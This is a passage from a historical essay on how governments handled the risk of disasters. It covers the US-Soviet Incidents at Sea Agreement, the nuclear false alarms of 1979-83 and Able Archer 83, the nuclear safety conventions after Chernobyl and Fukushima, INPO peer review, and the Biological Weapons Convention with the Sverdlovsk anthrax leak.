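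The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other and not to hinder the other side's formations. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises the agreement as requiring ships on surveillance to keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to FAS, the navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to review how the agreement is working. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

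A captain can't always prevent a collision if the other ship keeps coming, so each navy needed the other to change its conduct. Each could also see most violations from its own ships, so neither needed inspectors.

The agreement came under strain in April 1980, less than four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, and after two more incidents the head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the annual review. But the agreement outlasted the dispute and the Soviet Union. The U.S. Navy (2018) reported that American and Russian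 officers held that year's review in Moscow.

Other states copied the idea. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. The United States and China signed a maritime safety accord in 1998, but it set up consultations rather than detailed rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died.

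### Three attacks that did not happen

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes. The usual explanation is that a technician had loaded a training tape into the live computer, but UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

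The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a failing computer chip. NORAD continually sent test messages to other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and command posts saw reports of incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. It happened again three days later. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website, reconstructed the events from a Senate report and declassified papers, and notes that the accounts differ in places.

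Sources disagree on the date of even the best-known story about these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call reporting a Soviet attack and was about to telephone the president when he learned that the report was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when early-warning satellites that had been in service for only a year reported incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the report. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with preventing a panicked retaliation by not informing his superiors. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds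 instead that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away. He argues that commanders who expected a surprise attack would have challenged it, but acknowledges that the General Staff may simply have distrusted the new satellites.

| False alarm | Who knew at the time | When the public learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | American commanders, then Moscow | Within a day or so | NORAD kept training tapes off its main system |
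| NORAD, June 1980 | American commanders, then Moscow | Within days | Engineers changed the test messages and added checks for errors |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Soviet officers | 1993, through a retired general's article | Soviet engineers corrected the warning system |

The Soviet alarm had no effect on diplomacy because it was secret, but the American ones were public. UPI reported that Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the "tremendous danger" of the 1979 error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that false alerts were not rare and that "complacency" about them disturbed him. In a 1980 memo that Time quotes, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter to expect more misleading signals but said there was "no chance" that anyone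 would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer data.

Bad relations after the invasion of Afghanistan made a new agreement unlikely. The United States could also repair its own computers without Soviet help, whereas neither navy could end the collisions alone. The repairs made the Soviet Union safer too, since false alarms endanger both sides, but each side can reduce its own false alarms in private. A joint remedy would require each government to reveal something about how its warning system works. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange early-warning data at a centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

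### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. In the 1983 scenario, a conventional war in Europe escalated to nuclear strikes. The timing was bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later reported that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

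The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990. It interviewed more than 75 officials and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists the Soviet reactions that the board found. The Soviet Union and its allies flew more than 36 intelligence missions, used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and stopped almost all other military flights from 4 to 10 November. The exercise also had unfamiliar features, including new NATO procedures for releasing weapons and some aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four departures from earlier exercises.

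Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw a report on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were being armed and held at 30 minutes' readiness. He advised his commander not to raise American readiness. Weeks later, he saw another report, that a Soviet air army had prepared for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a 1989 memo republished by the National Security Archive, Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

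Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that the war scare is a myth. East German officers knew the exercise's scenario beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The staff of RYaN, the KGB project that supposedly raised the alarm, were still studying whether computers could help predict an attack, and they did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the simulated use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 November and discussed only domestic business. Miles traces most claims of a near-war to Gordievsky, whose account no Soviet document has confirmed.

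His criticism is persuasive about the Soviet leadership but less so about the air force. Perroots noted that Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert, so the evidence for it does not depend on him. In reply, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) accepted that the Soviet air units had gone to an abnormally high alert, but pointed out that no other Soviet strategic forces had joined them. The dates also make it harder to link the alert to the exercise. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) corrects the common claim that the exercise ran from 2 to 11 November, and Miles dates it from the 7th. The alert began on the 2nd, five days before the exercise on that dating.

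The board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". The evidence fits a military precaution better than an imminent first strike. The situation could still have become dangerous if NATO had responded by raising its readiness.

### Reagan and the agreements of 1987

A war scare can influence policy even if the danger was exaggerated, because leaders act on what they believe. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, makes this point about Able Archer and argues that President Reagan's belief that the Soviets were afraid helped lead him to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

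But the diary entry does not mention Able Archer, and Reagan may not yet have known how Soviet forces had reacted. Jones and colleagues report that his daily intelligence briefings during the exercise did not mention it or the Soviet response. In June 1984, five months after the speech, he called the evidence "really scary" after reading a CIA memorandum. He also had other reasons to worry about nuclear war. In October 1983 he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

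Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1988 that the president had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. According to McFarlane, Reagan thought it best to ignore reports of Soviet fear. The National Security Archive thinks Reagan's diary contradicts this, and the diary does show that he wanted to reassure Moscow. But it can't show that he would have kept to a harder line without the war scare.

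The connection to the agreements of 1987 is even weaker. Senators Sam Nunn and Henry Jackson were already urging the two powers to set up centres for sharing information in a nuclear emergency before Able Archer. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their first summit, in November 1985, to have experts study the idea, and the two governments signed an agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987. The centres, in Washington and Moscow, opened the following year. They exchange routine notifications, such as notice of missile tests, while the hotline is reserved for the leaders.

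The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Reagan had proposed eliminating the main missiles in this class in November 1981, two years before Able Archer, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks less than two weeks after the exercise ended. The breakthrough came earlier in 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that the United States also limit its research on missile defence. Gorbachev had been in the Politburo in 1983, but according to Miles he later confirmed that Able Archer had never come to his attention, so the exercise is very unlikely to have taught him to compromise.

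### What people learn from a lucky escape

A near-miss may even make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants rated a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. His decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that a design flaw destroyed it, and some that the flaw appeared but chance saved the spacecraft. They rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure.

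In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Everyone was given the same odds of damage to the rover, but some also learned that it had survived earlier storms undamaged. About 75 per cent of that group chose to drive, compared with about 13 per cent of the others.

Past luck should not affect a decision when the odds are known, but people can reasonably learn something from survival when the odds are uncertain. Suppose someone thinks a storm is equally likely to carry a 10 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of disaster, an average of 25 per cent. After three safe passages, their estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. That is still a serious risk, and people who treat each escape as a success will underestimate it.

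These decisions concerned imaginary spacecraft, so they are only suggestive evidence of how governments behave. Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that the effect can reverse. People became more cautious when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when they saw it as a disaster they had avoided. Kennedy described Cuba in the first way, as events that had nearly become unmanageable. Brown's memo on the false alarms was closer to the second, since it stressed that people had caught the computer errors.

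Organisations have further reasons not to learn. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and close calls in the American nuclear forces. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, test data misled NORAD again. Sagan found that the causes of an accident are often ambiguous, that people who fear blame leave things out of their reports, and that secrecy keeps one unit from learning what went wrong in another. Soviet submarine commanders likewise left the incident on B-59 out of their report, and companies that run AI systems have similar reasons to keep quiet about failures. Governments can also withdraw information they have already disclosed.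 According to the National Security Archive, the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its published history in 2025.

Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear weapons, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that governments mistake luck for control. He calls an outcome lucky when something other than working safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion. The distinction is useful but fits some close calls better than others. In November 1979 officers checked the computer's warning against separate radars and satellites, as they were meant to. Petrov's alarm looks like luck if everything depended on him, and more like control if his superiors also doubted the satellites. Perroots's decision is the clearest case of luck. The board called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he kept American forces calm without knowing how far the Soviet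 alert had gone.

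## Chernobyl and the nuclear safety conventions

Three reactor accidents are useful to compare because states took all of them to the IAEA, with very different results. In the years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines. Exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, states adopted two binding conventions. After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, they agreed on an action plan and later a declaration, neither of which was binding.

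### Three Mile Island and the voluntary guidelines

The Three Mile Island accident began with a cooling failure, and the operators' mistakes made it worse. About 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report led the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to reform operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants.

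International law had a gap when the accident happened, since no general treaty obliged a country to warn others about a reactor accident. The Option Space argues that the accident exposed no such gap, only failures the United States could fix at home, but the US government had noticed it. The American delegate told the experts who drafted the 1986 conventions that his government had put forward a proposal in 1981. Until the previous few months, he said, other countries "had not been ready to adopt such conventions". His remarks appear in the drafting record, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

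Some of the preparation predated Three Mile Island. The Nordic countries signed an emergency assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and the agency sent its members model agreements in June 1967, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). France signed agreements with Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981 that covered any event with possible radiation effects across the border but exempted military secrets.

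In February 1982 the IAEA's Board asked for a study of how countries could help each other after a nuclear accident. The GAO (1985), the US Congress's auditing office, reported that 44 of 56 countries told the agency in 1982 that they might need outside help with a major accident. In January 1984 the IAEA published its *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). A second set, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), covered notification. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, wrote it in May 1984 and the agency printed it in January 1985, though some later accounts date it to 1984 or 1986. The Three Mile Island accident may well have prompted both sets of guidelines, but neither mentions it.

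No government had to follow either set, and the IAEA's technical safety standards were also voluntary. In a 1983 survey, only nine governments said they had officially adopted the standards, and three of those had no nuclear power plants, according to GAO's 1988 report *Nuclear Power Safety*. From 1982 the agency also offered teams of experts to review how plants operated, but the teams came only at a government's invitation and had never visited Chernobyl.

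### Chernobyl and the Soviet delay

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, during a test of whether a turbine could supply electricity in a power cut until the diesel generators started. The operators had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off some safety systems, according to GAO. On the morning of 28 April, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected abnormal radiation and first suspected their own reactors. Swedish officials then questioned the Soviet government, which announced the accident that evening.

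Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, said that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Gorbachev later recalled that he heard the news on the morning of 26 April and that its seriousness was still unclear when the Politburo held an emergency meeting (NucNet's *Gorbachev*). The confusion was probably real at first, but on 27 April the authorities evacuated nearly 50,000 people from Pripyat, the town beside the plant, and still told no other government.

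The Soviet Union had helped write the 1985 guidelines, so it knew what its neighbours would expect. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, whether a convention would have made a difference in April, he said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

### From guidelines to conventions

Gorbachev himself called for a system of notification and mutual help in *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986), which he sent to Blix and the agency circulated in June. He suggested putting the system into one or more conventions. He also used the letter to complain about attempts to exploit nuclear accidents to raise international tension, and to press President Reagan to agree to a nuclear test ban.

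The IAEA's Board had already ordered the drafting on 21 May and told the drafters to take the two sets of guidelines into account. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July to consider drafts by the agency's staff, and finished on 15 August. Their notification text borrowed heavily from the guidelines.

| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice for agreements between neighbours | Binds every state that joins |
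| What to report | A release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same words, with "for another State" added |
| Practical trigger | The plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities, and the emergency planning zone crosses a border | None |
| Data to send | The accident, the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures | Much the same list |
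| Joint planning and exercises | Recommended | Left to separate agreements |

The 1986 convention therefore gained legal force but lost some of the guidelines' practical detail, as Argentina's expert complained.

The longest argument was over whether states should have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. India, France, Argentina and others wanted states to report every accident that could spread dangerous radiation abroad, whatever its source. Until the day before the final session, the American delegate had instructions to oppose even an implied reference to weapons. India's delegate pointed out that if accidents with weapons were as unlikely as their owners said, the owners would have almost nothing to report. The delegates compromised on Article 3, which says states "may" report accidents that the convention does not require them to report. The five declared nuclear powers promised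 to do so voluntarily.

The IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September 1986 without a vote. Fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed them that day. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so on 27 October. By the time Blix reported to the United Nations that autumn, about 60 states had signed.

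### What the notification convention requires

Under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), the duty to notify covers civil and military reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste, and many uses of radioactive isotopes. The duty begins when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect radiation safety in another country.

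The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures. The IAEA passes on the warning, and every party keeps a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

However, the convention does not define "radiological safety significance", and the country that had the accident is the first to judge it. Switzerland wanted a simpler test, under which a country would notify others whenever it took measures to protect its own population from radiation. That test would have required the Soviet Union to notify other countries by 27 April, because it evacuated Pripyat. Under the adopted text, Soviet officials could still have said that they expected no serious fallout abroad. That defence would have been weak, because the duty covers releases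 that "may" cross a border, but nobody could have overruled them in time. GAO reported that some countries feared the convention would allow the same delay again.

The convention has no rules on preventing accidents, no penalties for failing to report them and no compensation for victims. It also lets states opt out of binding dispute settlement when they join. Western European governments put their losses from Chernobyl, mostly contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to discuss payment and called the food restrictions unnecessary. The second convention, on assistance, does not oblige states to send help. Luxembourg's expert thought it absurd that a country could cause an accident and then charge a neighbour for help in dealing with it.

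These gaps made the conventions easier to accept. Brazil's expert welcomed their lack of financial implications, and the American and Belgian experts said much the same about the IAEA's budget. Reporting an accident is politically damaging for a government, and it must do so just when it most wants to keep quiet. But in the summer of 1986 no government knew where the next reactor accident would happen, and all of them wanted to be warned if it happened in another country.

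### Operators as hostages of each other

Governments and companies also feared for the nuclear industry. A delegate at the September conference called Chernobyl "a near-fatal blow" to nuclear energy, according to an IAEA record. Operators elsewhere could lose public support and future orders even though they had done nothing wrong.

Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, examines this dependence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO. He argues that after Three Mile Island, American utilities realised that a serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them, because the public and the regulator would not judge each utility separately. This gave well-run companies a selfish reason to care about badly run ones.

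Suppose 50 companies run reactors. Forty-nine each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, and the last has a 1 in 200 chance. The chance of an accident somewhere is then about 1 per cent, and the one poor performer accounts for half of it. If a good company eliminated its risk, the total would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. If the good companies brought the poor one up to their standard, the total would fall by about 0.5 points.

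Nuclear companies shared an interest in safety, but each could still save money on it and hope that the others behaved better, so INPO needed ways to put pressure on its members. Its inspection teams, which included engineers on loan from other utilities, graded each plant from 1 to 5. INPO's president revealed the grades to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a failing plant had to face the executives whose companies it put at risk. The utilities' own mutual insurer required INPO membership and used the grades in setting premiums. American law also gave the companies a financial stake in each other's safety by requiring every reactor owner to contribute to the damages after a large accident.

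The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of this pressure. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees therefore gives the NRC much of the credit for INPO's influence, because companies knew that the regulator could act if they ignored their peers.

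The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Stricter federal rules also helped, and their effect is hard to separate from INPO's. Most utilities had a local monopoly, so unlike companies in many industries, they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor.

In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's peer reviews and exchange of operating experience. WANO was weaker than INPO because it had no common regulator and no insurer that could raise every member's premiums, and at first its members could decide whether to have a review at all. After Fukushima, WANO committed to reviewing every plant about once every four years.

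### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments took much longer to agree on binding safety rules than on the duty to notify. After Chernobyl, Blix thought some of the IAEA's standards could become minimum rules for all countries. Gorbachev had suggested international verification "where appropriate", and the Soviet delegation presented a plan for a wider safety regime in September 1986 (the IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime for the Safe Development* (1986)). The United States and many others objected that compulsory standards and inspections would infringe their sovereignty, cost too much and bring doubtful benefits. In the test-ban talks, by contrast, the United States had wanted inspectors and the Soviet Union had refused them.

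The collapse of the Soviet Union renewed the pressure for a treaty because Western governments worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors in countries with little money and weak regulators. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. Its parties must give an independent regulator adequate powers, assess the safety of their civil power plants and prepare for emergencies. If they cannot bring an unsafe plant up to standard, they should close it as soon as practically possible, but they may take their energy needs and the social and economic effects into account.

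Every three years each party writes a report on how it meets these duties. Other parties read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The discussions are confidential, and the convention contains no penalties. Its drafters called it an "incentive convention" because they expected governments to improve safety out of common interest and to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers.

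Japan's experience suggests that peer review can achieve little when a government does not want to change. The convention requires an effective separation between the regulator and the bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan took part in the reviews for more than a decade while its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. It created an independent regulator only in 2012, after Fukushima.

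### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Like Chernobyl, the accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events. But the wind carried most of the airborne radioactivity out over the Pacific, and the serious contamination on land was in Japan.

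In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that encouraged governments to reassess their reactors and invite more international reviews. Switzerland wanted something stronger, and in 2013 it proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused long-term off-site contamination. Countries would also have had to apply this aim to existing plants.

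The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules in the meantime. The amendment could also have forced owners of old reactors to make expensive changes. A diplomatic conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, failed to reach consensus on the amendment and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The declaration accepts the Swiss aim for new plants but calls only for "reasonably practicable" improvements to existing ones. It is not legally binding. The European Union had already written a similar aim into a binding directive in July 2014, so a firmer rule was possible among governments that shared a legislature and a court.

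### What explains the different outcomes

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in other countries | None | Fallout and food losses across Europe | Slight |
| Existing forum | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA and the safety convention's meetings |
| Ready text | Model agreements on assistance | Guidelines on notification and assistance | Swiss amendment, from 2013 |
| Position of major powers | Washington proposed an agreement in 1981 | Moscow and Washington supported conventions | Washington and Moscow opposed the amendment |
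| Cost of the main proposal | Low | Low | High for old reactors |
| Result | Voluntary guidelines | Two binding conventions | Action plan and declaration |

The IAEA existed in all three cases, so its existence cannot explain why the results differed. It does help explain why governments could act so quickly in 1986, since both blocs were members and the agency's staff could draft treaties. The guidelines also shortened the work, but they had been available for more than a year before Chernobyl without becoming law, and the American proposal had been available for five years.

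Cross-border harm fits the evidence better. Of the three accidents, only Chernobyl seriously damaged other countries, and it persuaded governments to turn advice into an obligation. But cross-border harm cannot be the whole explanation. After Chernobyl, governments in the same forum agreed within months to a binding duty to notify each other of accidents, but took eight years to agree on binding safety rules. They accepted notification sooner because it required little of them in normal times, while common standards threatened their control over their own reactors. The Swiss amendment failed for a similar reason.

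The importance of Soviet politics is harder to judge. The notification convention could have taken effect without the Soviet Union, but it would not have bound the country whose silence had caused the anger. Gorbachev's support, and the detailed account that Soviet experts gave the IAEA in August 1986, made it easier for Western governments to treat Moscow as a partner. A Soviet leader who kept denying the danger would probably have delayed the conventions or weakened them further.

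### Has the duty to notify worked?

The convention has had few serious tests since 1986, because most accidents have had no important effects abroad. In December 1987 the European Community also adopted its own alert system, under which a member must warn the others when it takes widespread measures to protect its public from radiation. This trigger is close to the one Switzerland had proposed in Vienna. In June 2008 Slovenia used the system after a coolant leak at its Krško plant that harmed no one, although it first told Austria by mistake that the alert was an exercise.

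Japan kept the IAEA informed after the Fukushima accident, but its neighbours were not always satisfied. In April 2011 the plant's owner discharged more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no advance warning.

A more troubling case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that comes from spent nuclear fuel, but no country reported an accident. In 2019 a large group of European scientists concluded that the most likely source was Mayak, a Russian plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent fuel. Russia denied this. The convention covers reprocessing plants, but too little ruthenium reached other countries to endanger health there, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify even if the scientists were right.

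Two years later, in August 2019, an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Officials gave incomplete and changing accounts, and several Russian stations in the network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. No harmful release is known to have reached another country, so this case probably also fell below the threshold. In both cases other governments learned what they could from their own instruments, as Sweden had in 1986.

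## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Like the nuclear safety conventions, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 provides no inspectors to establish the facts when a government stays silent about an accident. It banned a whole class of weapons without a recent disaster to prompt it. Japan had killed thousands of people in China by spreading plague and other diseases, but those attacks had ended with the Second World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 followed repeated use of poison gas, most recently by Iraq, and set up an inspectorate.

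### Nixon's renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) show that the review behind this decision began in April, when Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a study because he expected growing criticism at home of the chemical and biological programmes. American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam had already made the programmes unpopular. The president's science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons altogether. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, sent him papers arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use.

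The military case against biological weapons was strong. A living agent takes days to make people ill, depends on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also did not need biological weapons to deter a biological attack, because it had nuclear weapons.

But American officials may have understated what the weapons could do. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. The review suggests that planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap way to counter American nuclear weapons, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries they were not worth having. If so, the United States gave up its biological weapons partly because it was vulnerable to other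 countries' use of them.

An accident had also drawn attention to the programmes. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, after an aircraft released nerve agent in a test. The army paid the ranchers without accepting responsibility, and Congress held hearings. A nerve agent leak on Okinawa in July 1969 brought more criticism. An article in Issues in Science and Technology questions whether an incident with a chemical agent could explain a decision about biological ones. This objection isn't conclusive, because officials and critics discussed the two programmes together. The sheep deaths helped start the review but explain little about its result. If they had decided the matter, Nixon would be expected to have given up chemical weapons, but he kept them and only repeated an American promise not to use lethal ones first.

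### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a draft treaty in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Earlier negotiations had covered chemical and biological weapons together, but Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Nixon's decision memorandum endorsed the draft's aims. The Soviet Union opposed the separation until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014) says in his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. States signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

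The BWC prohibits states from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because a laboratory may grow the same organism for a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty created no organisation to check compliance. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

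The United States could accept these terms easily because it was already disarming, so even an unreliable promise from others was a gain. The Soviet Union had an incentive to keep a secret programme while its main rival gave up its own, as one would expect from the deterrence payoffs set out earlier when nobody can verify restraint.

### The Soviet programme

Leitenberg finds that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Reserve factories could have produced thousands of tons of agent within a year of being ordered to start. The available delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

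The papers on the original Soviet decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it partly to Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West and promised the military new weapons to win support for genetic engineering. Moscow may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. After Nixon's announcement, an American double agent told Soviet intelligence that the United States was continuing in secret. This deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, according to a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that is summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg later told Congress that he had interviewed former officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision. The Central Intelligence Agency did keep a small stock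 of biological agents in defiance of Nixon's order, but this became public only in 1975, too late to explain a decision made in 1971.

### The Sverdlovsk leak

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people, because maintenance workers had not replaced a filter. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten or handled infected meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

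A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report that October. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC but could not prove the charge. The dispute continued through the 1980s (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The Soviet story was plausible because anthrax already occurred among livestock in the region, and animals had died there that spring. Meselson, whom American intelligence had asked to review the evidence, told the Senate in 1989 that it supported the Soviet account.

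Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the truth to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992. Meselson then took a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports where 66 of the patients had probably been during the first week of April. Sixty of them were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Bad meat could not explain why the human and animal cases lined up with the wind on that day.

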